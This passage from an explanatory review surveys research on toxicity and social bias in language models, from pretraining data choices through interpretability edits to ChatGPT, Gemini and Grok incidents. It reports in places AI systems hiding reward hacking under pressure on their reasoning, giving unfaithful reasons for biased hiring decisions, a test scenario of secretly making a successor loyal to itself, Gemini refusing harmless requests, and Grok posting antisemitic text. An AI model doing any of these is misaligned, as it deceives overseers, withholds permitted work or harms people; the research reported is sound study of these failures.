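The researchers tested the idea on a toy model with four internal numbers at each position. It learned sequences from three artificial sources with 12 features in total. The directions representing 12 features can't all be at right angles in four dimensions, and at least one pair must overlap by 0.43 or more. The researchers made one source rarer than the other two and trained the model ten times on each mixture. The rare source's features were the most entangled, but as that source's share of the data grew, their entanglement fell towards the other features' average of about 0.8. By analogy,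 a model trained on little toxic text would represent toxicity in almost the same direction as something more common.

A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a concept from a model's internal numbers. In the Olmo models, each probe used one small component to judge whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained on 25% 4chan text. That gain is small, but more components reached high accuracy, which matters because steering used only the 30 best. However, a probe's accuracy measures how easily toxicity can be read, and is weak evidence of how much the direction for toxicity overlaps with other concepts. The link between the toy model and the Olmo models is therefore plausible but incomplete.

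Another of their checks suggests a risk in using this method against prejudice. They listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. For the model trained on 4chan, the list included "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jew" and "Jews". For the clean model, it included "hate", but also "Gay" and "rapper". Steering a model away from such a direction might stop it from mentioning these groups as well as from insulting them. This is only a hint, because these directions came from different probes than the ones used for steering. But Perspective API often mistakes mentions of such groups for toxicity, so a model that simply avoided mentioning them could look like a success.

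### Labelling harmful text

Developers can also keep harmful text but mark it as harmful. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models of 124 million parameters, tiny even for the time. A toxicity classifier scored every sentence in 3.3 billion tokens of text, and a program put a "good" or "bad" marker before each one. The model learned to predict both kinds of sentence, along with their markers. When people used the model, the program started the model's text with the "good" marker.

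The average toxicity of the model's writing, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with markers. Filtering out the worst documents was the next best method for reducing toxicity, but it lowered the model's accuracy on a language test, while the markers did not. Introducing the markers late, after ordinary pretraining on half or nine-tenths of the text, worked less well than using them from the start. The same classifier wrote the labels and scored the results, which probably makes the method look better than it is. Korbak and colleagues did not include RLHF among the late corrections because they could not get it to work competitively.

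Li and colleagues tested two similar labelling methods on their own models. The better one began each training text with a sentence stating whether the text was toxic. This lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 19.0 but its RealToxicityPrompts score only from 31.2 to 30.1, so how well labels work can evidently depend on the kind of toxic text.

### Rewriting it

Labelled text still contains the original insults. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rewrote much of the harmful text instead. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, after classifiers had rated the web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). Their recipe had several parts:

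- Rewriting. Another model turned text rated 1 to 3 into material that explains the subject and its dangers.
- Refusals. Text rated 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request, such as for help with harassment or discrimination, and an assistant declines and explains why.
- Moral education. The dialogues were then turned into articles about why such behaviour is wrong.
- Tags. A special marker appeared at random points in harmful passages. When the finished model wrote, a program compared several possible continuations and discarded the half most likely to lead to the marker.

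One original was a web page about postcards of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a parent explains such a picture to a child and says that lynchings are "often connected to racism". Training on this version exposes a model to the racism together with an explanation. But rewriting can remove history along with the harmful text. The opening of the conversation, the part Maini and colleagues print, leaves out the city, the year, that the victims were Black, and that people bought these postcards as souvenirs.

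All the models then had the same post-training, which included teaching them to refuse harmful requests. Immediately afterwards, they differed little in safety. The researchers then trained them on school mathematics problems, because even harmless extra training can weaken a model's safeguards. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this extra training.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests fulfilled |
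|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same plus tags, used to choose continuations | about 8% |

The increase from 38.8% to 43.8% supports the argument against filtering, since the model that had read only safe text was the easiest to misuse. But rewritten text alone lowered the rate to only about five points below the unfiltered model's. Most of the improvement came from the refusals, moral lessons and tags, which teach a model how to respond to harm or help a program to avoid it. The results therefore support teaching a model about harmful text more than they support leaving the text as it is. The overall rates also combine many kinds of harm, so they don't show whether the models became less willing to help with discrimination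 in particular.

Adding tags during pretraining worked much better than adding them afterwards. When Maini and colleagues added them only in the imitation stage, the model still complied with about 30% of harmful requests.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same recipe to test when to introduce this material. They trained some models on it from the start, others on only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, and one set on only safe text throughout. The base models trained on only safe text were the least safe. With ordinary text generation, the safest were those for which the additional material was introduced after 20% or 60% of pretraining.

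Their probes also test whether a model is easier to correct when it separates safe and harmful text internally. Models trained with tags from the very beginning separated the two most clearly, but they were the safest only when a program used the tags to choose among continuations. A clear representation of harm seems to help if the correction uses it, but it does not make a model behave well by itself.

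### Text about how AI systems behave

Developers can also add examples of good conduct. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this with text about AI. Much writing about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes machines that deceive people or seize power. The researchers suspected that a model learns from such text how an AI is expected to behave.

They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One read ordinary web text. Another read web text filtered with a blocklist, which flagged about 9% of the text and removed most discussion of AI, including villains such as HAL 9000. Other models read the ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice and behaved either well or badly. The documents about good conduct also explained why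 the AI had rejected the harmful option.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action, which the researchers call misaligned, on questions that had matching synthetic documents. Post-training consisted of imitation training and DPO. The prompt in the final test described the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

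| Text about AI | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Bad conduct added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad conduct added only near the end of pretraining | 67% | 42% |
| Good conduct added throughout | 9% | 9% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more, and the advantage remained after post-training. It also held for questions without matching documents, where the base model's rate fell from 40% to 22% with filtering and to 6% with good examples. However, average performance on tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

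The model that had read about bad conduct throughout pretraining was worse than the ordinary one at first but better after post-training, which resembles the 4chan result. But when the bad examples came only near the end of pretraining, the model was still worse than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this, and since they trained each version only once, some of the difference may be chance. "Bad data leads to good models" is at best true under conditions nobody can yet specify.

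### What would have to hold for prejudice

Tice and colleagues measured how a model acts when it plays an AI assistant, not how it treats women, Black applicants or any other protected group. Their result would apply to bias only if documents about fair conduct affected behaviour that a model learns from a very different kind of text.

The synthetic documents were about AI systems, and the test asked the model to act as one. A model learns what nurses are like from text about nurses, and adding stories about a fair-minded AI doesn't change that text. Such documents might therefore help when a model screens CVs, because it is acting as an AI, but do little when it writes a story set in a hospital.

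The test questions also described the harmful action and the alternative in full. A model sometimes faces such a choice with overt bias, for example when an employer asks it to reject older applicants. With covert bias, such as dialect prejudice, nothing in the request shows that the model has a choice. Documents about good conduct could help only if the model learned to notice the dialect and ignore it.

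Developers would also have to agree on what good conduct is. Few people want an AI to deceive its developers, but people disagree about whether fairness means equal treatment or equal outcomes. Thousands of documents that took one side could easily over-correct the model. The documents would have to cover each kind of prejudice, since their effect may be narrow. Those in the experiment closely matched the test scenarios and hardly changed the models' general personality traits. Stories about virtuous AI characters worked much less well.

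### Experiments on social bias

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, the most direct test on social bias so far, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained small models to fill in missing words, using about 100 million words of text. Classifiers marked 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful. The researchers either deleted these sentences or had a larger model rewrite them, then measured how often the trained models preferred stereotyped sentences on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs.

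Deleting the toxic sentences clearly reduced stereotyping and slightly harmed general performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance by a similar amount but reduced stereotyping less, so the extra reduction came from removing toxic content. Rewriting reduced stereotyping surprisingly little, perhaps because the larger model added its own biases to the text.

This is the opposite of the ranking in *Safety Pretraining*, where rewriting worked better than removal. But Trhlik and colleagues gave their models no feedback training. Those who want to keep harmful text accept that it makes the base model worse, and claim only that it makes later correction more effective. To test that claim on prejudice, researchers would need to train models on the same text with the prejudiced passages kept, labelled, rewritten or removed, and then give all the models the same feedback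 training. They could then compare the models on questions about named groups, on dialect and in paired hiring audits. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured stereotypes at more than 780 points in the training of several models. In OLMo 2 1B, most of the bias appeared in the first 7% of pretraining, as the model learned basic language skills, and it changed little during post-training. This is a reason to address bias early, but it also casts doubt on how much post-training can correct, whatever text a model has read. However, the benchmarks compare the probabilities of whole sentences, so an assistant could write fewer stereotypes after post-training and still get the same score.

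Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 mixtures of pretraining text. Removing Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on both benchmarks but moved race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier rated highest raised the stereotype score on CrowS-Pairs by 3.7 percentage points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points across ten models that differed only in their random seed, so comparing one model per mixture can't show which mixture is better for that kind of bias. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) reports similarly inconsistent results from further training models of up to 8 billion parameters on debiased text.

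Adding text can also change the proportions that create a stereotype, which toxicity labels and filters don't do. Trhlik and colleagues took every sentence containing a gendered word and added a copy with the gender swapped, so "the nurse said she would be back" also appeared with "he". The text grew by 59%, and the model became clearly less biased while performing almost as well after longer training. Randomly swapping references to race and gender worked even better and slightly improved performance. These methods apply to harmless sentences, which filters have to leave alone. But a program that swaps every gendered word also adds "most nurses are men" alongside "most nurses are women", so the model learns from the falsehood as often as from the fact.

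## Inside the model: removed or suppressed

Developers rely heavily on post-training to correct models because rebalancing pretraining text sentence by sentence is laborious. Post-training may delete a stereotype or only suppress it, and a suppressed stereotype can return when the suppression fails, for example when a question looks harmless. Researchers can't tell which happened from the model's answers alone, because a model without the stereotype and a model that suppresses it may write the same sentence. They therefore examine the calculations inside the model and change them to see what happens.

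### Reading and changing activations

A language model uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. The model computes the activations by applying the weights to a particular text, so they differ from one text to the next. It processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer every token has its own list of activations. The medium-sized version of GPT-2 has 24 layers, and each list has 1,024 numbers. Each layer adds to the numbers in the list, and the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token.

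To find a direction that represents a concept, researchers run the model on two sets of texts that differ in that concept, such as CVs with men's names and CVs with women's names. They average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction pointing from one group towards the other. Multiplying a new activation by this direction gives a number, its projection, which measures how far the activation lies towards one group or the other. Researchers can instead find such a direction by training a probe on labelled examples.

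A direction that reveals a concept may not affect the model's answers. Researchers test this by changing the activations and observing the output. Steering adds or subtracts a direction, while activation patching copies activations from one run into another. For example, a researcher could record the probability of "she" after "The carpenter said that", then repeat the run with the activations for "carpenter" at one layer replaced by those for "nurse". If "she" becomes more likely, the copied activations carry some of the association between nurses and women. Repeating the test at each layer shows where the association matters most.

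### Toxic components after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used these methods on GPT-2 medium, already an old model. They trained a probe on about 562,000 comments labelled as toxic or harmless, then searched the model's weights for neurons that pointed in the same direction as the probe. Neurons are small units that each add a fixed pattern to the activations when they are active. Some of these patterns made insults and obscenities more likely. Subtracting just one of them in the last layer lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

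DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the score further, to 0.208, but left the toxic patterns almost unchanged. Small adjustments throughout the earlier layers had together shifted the activations mostly out of the region that triggers the toxic neurons. When Lee and colleagues made a few of those neurons easier to trigger, the model became as toxic as before.

This is roughly what we would expect from the training formula, because its penalty for moving away from the starting model favours small changes, just large enough to make the rejected answers less likely. Lee and colleagues suggest that the penalty explains why the changes were so small and widely distributed, but they did not test this by training a model without it.

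The toxic neurons explain only a small part of DPO's effect. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested four models, including GPT-2 medium. In each original model, they changed only the 256 most toxic neurons, setting them to their average activity after DPO. This reproduced 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered toxicity from 0.496 to 0.241, but changing these neurons lowered it only to 0.488.

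The rest of the effect came from small changes in almost all the neurons. Slightly more than half moved the activations away from toxicity, and the others moved them towards it. When Yang and colleagues patched all the neurons in the first group, toxicity in Llama fell to 0.278, close to the result of DPO. So there is no single component that a developer could check or remove. The weights again changed very little, which is consistent with suppression, but many small changes can have a large effect. The reversal in GPT-2 is stronger evidence that the harmful ability survives, but it comes from one small model.

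### Drifting back towards pretraining

Further training is another way to test whether post-training removed a behaviour or suppressed it. If the behaviour was removed, the model should have to learn it again from scratch. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models instead tend to drift back towards their pretrained behaviour, a property they call elasticity.

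Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data. A model with limited capacity fits a huge dataset at the expense of a small one. When further training disturbs the model, the theory predicts that

size of dataset × change in the model's fit to it ≈ the same for every dataset

If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the post-training data, the fit to the post-training data should therefore worsen about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force pulls on both but the softer one stretches further.

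In the main experiment, researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. One version used positive and negative film reviews, and the other used safe and unsafe answers. Models trained on more good examples scored higher at first, but fell faster and ended lower after training on the bad examples. Their higher starting scores gave them further to fall, but would not by themselves explain why they finished lower. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining, as the theory predicts.

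The theory depends on a simplifying assumption about how the data is distributed, and the experiments used imitation training, not raters' comparisons. The second round of training also pushed the models directly towards bad behaviour, so it tested more than whether models passively return to their pretrained behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that most of the reversion comes from examples whose target answers differ most from what the corrected model would have written.

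Maini and colleagues' models became easier to misuse after training on school mathematics, so even harmless training can weaken a correction. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still lacked most knowledge of dangerous biology after thousands of steps of retraining on it. By this test, filtering can remove precise knowledge, whereas post-training seems mostly to suppress behaviour. None of these experiments measured how quickly a stereotype about a protected group returns.

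### When "black" is read as a colour

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied racial stereotypes by comparing Llama 3 70B before and after Meta's post-training. They wrote 9,232 prompts about stereotypes that link Black people with unpleasant traits, guilt and weapons. Direct prompts stated an association, such as black with "revolver" and white with "wallet", and asked how much the model agreed. Indirect prompts asked the model to pair the words itself. The researchers closely matched the two kinds of prompt in length, wording and content.

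| Llama 3 70B | Before post-training | After post-training | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a stated stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Post-training nearly eliminated agreement with the stated stereotypes but made the biased pairings much more common. Sun and colleagues propose that post-training makes a model cautious about race, but only when the model represents race internally. In the indirect prompts, "black" and "white" could mean race or colour. If the post-trained model treats them as colours, that caution would not take effect.

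They tested this with activation patching in the smaller Llama 3 8B. They asked the model whether a masked word referred to race or colour and recorded the probability of each answer. They then replaced the activations for the masked word with those for "black" or "white" from an indirect prompt. Their "race blind score" is the change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race", so a positive score means the copied activations shifted the model towards "color".

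In the post-trained model, the score was 0.188, almost the same as the 0.189 for prompts that were explicitly about colour. With names that suggest a race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the score was −0.345, so the model could still represent race when the context was clear. The base model's scores were all close to 0, which suggests that it kept both meanings available.

If missing awareness causes the biased pairings, adding awareness should reduce them. Sun and colleagues took the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the indirect prompts. This reduced biased pairings in the post-trained 8B model from 97.3% to 71.2%. The insertion worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18, perhaps because the words' meaning was already fixed by then.

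They also trained the model on 431 examples in which ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" received answers about race. The table shows the effect of changing different layers. The last column gives the share of responses that did not clearly answer the question.

| Layers trained | Biased pairings | Agreement with stated stereotypes | Biased BBQ answers | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
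| Early | 42.3% | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| Late | 58.7% | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |
| All | 42.4% | 0.5% | 31.1% | 16.8% |

Training the early layers reduced all three kinds of bias with little loss of usefulness. However, the training examples contained more than the meaning of two words. One included an answer about how Black and white employees often experience workplace policies differently because of unequal enforcement and corporate bias. The model may have improved because it learned about discrimination. Inserting the activations better isolates the effect of awareness, and its effect was much smaller.

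Another weakness is that the internal evidence comes from the post-trained 8B model, which showed little of the caution that awareness of race is supposed to trigger. Before these changes, it agreed with 61.1% of the stated stereotypes, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model.

### Do ambiguous words measure racial bias?

"Black" has negative associations that needn't involve race, as in "blackmail" and "black market", and many revolvers are black. If the post-trained model treats the word as a colour, pairing it with "guilty" or "revolver" may reflect these associations rather than prejudice against Black people.

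The control prompts support this objection. When Sun and colleagues added a cue that the words were colours, the post-trained 70B model made the supposedly biased pairing 93.6% of the time, about as often as without the cue. When they used names instead, the figure fell to 38.5%, so the model paired the negative words with White names more often than with Black ones. A model with a strong hidden prejudice against Black people should have shown some of it in the test with names.

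Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the intention behind it. This is a reasonable standard for harm, because a user who sees "black" next to "guilty" can't see which meaning the model represented. But the rise from 64.1% to 91.4% under this standard does not show that post-training strengthened the model's racial prejudice. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that a model's caution depends on whether it recognises that the subject is race. A test with other colours, such as grey and white, could show how much of the effect comes from colour alone. The case for covert bias doesn't depend on this experiment, because Hofmann and colleagues found dialect prejudice without using ambiguous words.

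Newer models also seem cautious mainly when a question looks like a test of bias. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that would not choose between a Brahmin (high caste) and a Chamar (low caste) to lead a temple committee. Yet it chose "Brahmin" to complete a sentence about a person others considered pure and sacred. Across seven models, refusals were more common for negative descriptions than positive ones (13.6% against 3.4% for race, and 8.7% against 1.0% for caste).

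This fits the idea that post-training blocks certain expressions of a stereotype, but Kumar and colleagues examined only the models' answers. The tasks also differed in ways other than how obvious they were. Choosing "Brahmin" may partly reflect knowledge of how Hindu society has traditionally ranked castes, which is different from endorsing the ranking.

### Hiring decisions and their written reasons

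A hidden influence on a model's decisions can also favour a disadvantaged group. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first repeated a simple hiring audit, which gave models a CV and an instruction not to discriminate, and found small gaps between groups. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates.

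The racial gap in one open model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 to 11 points when the prompt described Meta. With the same description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Removing the description's phrases praising diversity made little difference. Asking the three commercial models to write out their reasoning first eliminated the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to be highly selective.

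The written reasoning did not reveal the preference. Karvonen and Marks searched it for mentions of race or gender and had GPT-4o check it too, but found none. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which can reason at length before answering. In 63 cases, changing the candidate's apparent race or gender reversed the decision, yet the model always gave other reasons for its choice.

Other models sometimes mention race or gender in their written reasoning. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the same collection of CVs and found unmentioned preferences of about three to five points for women and for candidates with Black-sounding names. But in many other tests, the models cited race or gender too often for the researchers to count the preference as unmentioned. The researchers counted a factor as cited even when a model said it did not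 matter. Written reasoning can therefore expose some biases, but the absence of any mention of race or gender is not evidence that a model is fair.

Training pressure on what a model writes can make this problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put such pressure on the model's written reasoning. The pressure made terms related to reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high score) 61% less frequent, while the share of these shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

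### Neutralising race and gender

Since neither instructions nor written reasoning solved the problem, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' activations. They used a method called affine concept editing, which moves every candidate to the same neutral point on the directions for race and gender. It has four steps, which they applied at every layer:

1. Run the model on artificial examples that differ in the person's race or gender, and average the activations for each group.
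2. Subtract one group's average from the other's. Divide each number in the result by its usual spread, so that a few very large activations don't dominate, then scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Calculate the projection of each group's average onto u, and take the midpoint between the two as the neutral value b.
4. When the model processes a real CV, shift the activations for every token along u until their projection equals b.

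For one direction, the last step is

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where v is the original activation, v · u is its projection, and v′ is the edited activation. Suppose that the average projection is 4 for White candidates and −2 for Black candidates, so b is 1. If the activation for one candidate's name has a projection of 3, the edit moves it down by 2. If another's has a projection of −1.5, the edit moves it up by 2.5. Both are now at 1, and everything at right angles to the direction stays as it was.

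Using the midpoint matters because 0 may be far from the model's normal activations. In early trials, setting the projection to 0 worked for two models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced the gaps in all four open models, usually to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the CV indicated race only indirectly, by mentioning an alumni group from Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions. The artificial examples contained no such clue, so the direction seems to represent something more general than a list of names. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, which Karvonen and Marks cite, removed about half of the bias and transferred poorly between kinds of prompts.

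The side effects were modest. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point in two models, by 1.1 points in Gemma-3 27B and by 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. In settings where the models had shown no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. But the tests covered only Black and White candidates and only men and women, and the prompts usually had no detailed job description. Outsiders can't apply the method to commercial models, because it requires access to their activations.

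The edit also suppresses what the model has learned about race or gender without deleting it. The weights stay the same, and the original behaviour returns when the edit is switched off. But this suppression acts on the information behind a decision rather than on the words of the answer.

### More awareness of race or less?

Sun and colleagues reduced bias by making a model more aware of race, while Karvonen and Marks reduced it by making models less able to use race. The results are compatible because the models failed in different ways. In the word-pairing test, the model missed that the question could be about race, and a model can't avoid a racist answer if it doesn't recognise that the answer could be racist. In the hiring test, the models inferred the candidate's race from a name or a college and used it in a decision where it was irrelevant, so hiding race from them produces equal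 treatment.

The same caution might contribute to both results. In the test with names, the post-trained Llama model leaned slightly against the White names, just as the hiring models leaned towards Black candidates. Perhaps recognising race triggers a correction that sometimes goes too far, and neutralising race prevents that correction. This is speculative, since the experiments used different models and tasks, and neither group of researchers tried the other's intervention. If this explanation is right, making a hiring model more aware of race could widen its preference for Black candidates, and neutralising race in the word-pairing test could leave the biased associations in place.

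The right intervention therefore depends on the model's job. A program that only screens CVs rarely needs information about an applicant's race, so an employer could leave the edit on permanently. A general assistant needs information about race to help a user who describes racist treatment at work, or to recognise a slur in a message. Permanently neutralising race could make it worse at both. Disability is harder even in hiring, because a model can't suggest an accommodation if an edit stops it from using information about the applicant's disability.

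## Deployed systems: user data, public failures and the law

Most of the experiments so far used prompts that researchers wrote. Only the company that runs a chatbot can see what people ask it, so evidence about real users depends largely on what companies publish. OpenAI produced the first large study of this kind, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether ChatGPT answers the same request differently when the user's name is different.

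### ChatGPT and the user's name

ChatGPT can remember a name that a user mentions, and at the time of the study it had access to the name in about 15% of a user's chats. The researchers started with 1.1 million English requests that subscribers had sent up to January 2024, with personal details removed. They sorted these into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter, and tested six models in four steps:

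1. Take the user's first message and have the model answer it again under names typical of different groups, for example a woman's name and a man's name.
2. Show both answers to GPT-4o, which acts as the judge, without revealing which name received which answer.
3. Ask the judge whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and in which direction.
4. Subtract the share of pairs that go against the stereotype from the share that follow it.

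The last step matters because a chatbot's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes. In one real request, a user asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which ChatGPT sometimes interpreted as education and sometimes as engineering. Suppose women get the education answer 60% of the time and men 40%. In a random pair of one woman and one man, the woman gets education and the man engineering 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and the opposite happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so the net rate is 20%. If both got each answer half the time, each rate would be 25% and the net rate 0. The actual difference between women and men disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the request.

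In a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. Rates were highest on open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2% when users asked for a story, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. GPT-4o mini, the model the researchers examined most closely, showed no significant differences between groups in accuracy, clarity or other measures of quality. Even at 0.1%, ten million chats would contain about 10,000 stereotyped differences.

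Stereotypes were about twice as common when the user's name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from a profile the user had written. The profile comes with a standing instruction that it is irrelevant to 99% of requests, which may explain the lower rate, though the researchers did not test this.

The researchers compared the judge's ratings with people's. For gender, its ratings of 50 pairs of answers had a 0.86 correlation with the average human rating. The correlations for race were lower, at 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. Judges from Meta and Anthropic did not agree with people substantially better overall. The study's low rates of racial stereotyping are therefore less certain than its rates for gender.

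### What reinforcement learning changed

Eloundou and colleagues also tested four of the models as they were before reinforcement learning, using 18 tasks with relatively high bias and a random sample of chats. Gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common in the final models. Because all four had already gone through imitation training, this comparison isolates the effect of the later stages better than most, although OpenAI may also have made other corrections after imitation training.

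This seems to conflict with the dialect experiments, in which feedback training left covert bias largely in place. A name also only hints at a user's group, and a rater comparing two answers to Melissa can't see what Anthony would have received. One of the paper's examples suggests how the bias could still have fallen. When a user asked "What is 44:4", GPT-4o mini before reinforcement learning gave Melissa an answer about adults and infants and Anthony one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The final model gave both the correct answer, 11.

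A division problem has only one right answer, so a rater can reject a wrong one without noticing a stereotype in it. Training for accuracy may therefore remove some stereotypes as a side effect. It would help less with stories, where most of the remaining bias was. This is a guess from one example, and Eloundou and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from one or two responses.

The study can't settle the question about dialect, because changing a name leaves the user's spelling, grammar and choice of subject unchanged. Eloundou and colleagues cite separate research in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users whose profiles described weaker English or less education. Their study covered only first messages in English, two genders and four racial groups, and could not show what users did with the answers. Outsiders can't repeat it on the private chats, but OpenAI published enough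 of its setup for them to imitate the version with profiles. No laboratory appears to have published a later study of comparable scale on real requests, so the best figures are for models several generations old.

### Gemini's historical images

Some biases are obvious from a single answer, without statistics. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. The app had drawn historical figures with implausible races and sexes. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players or someone walking a dog, but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. Raghavan added that the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests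 because it treated them as sensitive.

Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, presented the tuning as a precaution against problems seen in earlier image generators. Those problems may well have come from training data, since a model that learns from unrepresentative pictures can draw the same kind of person every time. But the historical errors came from the tuning. Training data is an unlikely source of them, because most pictures of America's founders show white men.

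Google's explanation does not specify what kind of correction this was. "Tuning" could mean further training, possibly with human feedback, or it could mean adding instructions to a user's request before it reached Imagen 2, the model that drew the pictures. Only the first would be an example of training that over-corrected a model. The Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which contains a presidential order discussed below, attributes what is evidently the same incident to training, but Google's explanation is not specific enough to support that claim.

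Whatever the method, the mistake was to apply one idea of fairness to two kinds of request. A varied set of pictures is a reasonable choice when a user asks for a dog walker, who could be of any race. But the race of an eighteenth-century American statesman is a matter of historical fact. A rater who saw only requests like the one for a dog walker would have had no reason to object to the tuning.

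### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies publicly to posts on the social network X, failed in the opposite direction. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

xAI blamed a software update made late the previous evening. In the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update accidentally brought back old instructions about how Grok should interpret users' posts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that one of these made Grok mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then removed the old code and published Grok's new system prompt,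 the standing instructions that a model receives along with each request.

xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". That is plausible as an account of what triggered the posts, but it can't be the whole explanation. An instruction to match the tone of a conversation contains no Nazi propaganda. Grok must have learned how to write such text in training, most likely from human writing in its pretraining data, and its post-training was too weak to stop it once the instruction pushed the other way. InstructGPT had likewise followed instructions to write toxic text.

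xAI had at first suggested that Grok's training was a problem as well as its instructions. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), the company announced on the day of the posts that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it, and that it would update the model where its training could be improved. In Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, the computer scientist Talia Ringer said that a real fix would probably require retraining, and called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids". But Ringer was speaking before xAI published its explanation, and suspected that the company had quietly released a new model.

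The most direct way to separate the causes would be to test Grok on the same posts with and without the old instructions, then test other companies' models with those instructions. If the other models refused to join in, weak post-training would explain much of Grok's behavior.

This was also the second such incident in two months. In May 2025, Grok had produced Holocaust denial. xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" and promised additional checks on changes to Grok's prompts. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a congressional task force asked what those checks were and whether tests before either update had given any warning. A test of the model alone could easily have missed the problem, because users interact with a combination of the model, its instructions and filters, and a developer can change the instructions overnight.

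### Workday in court

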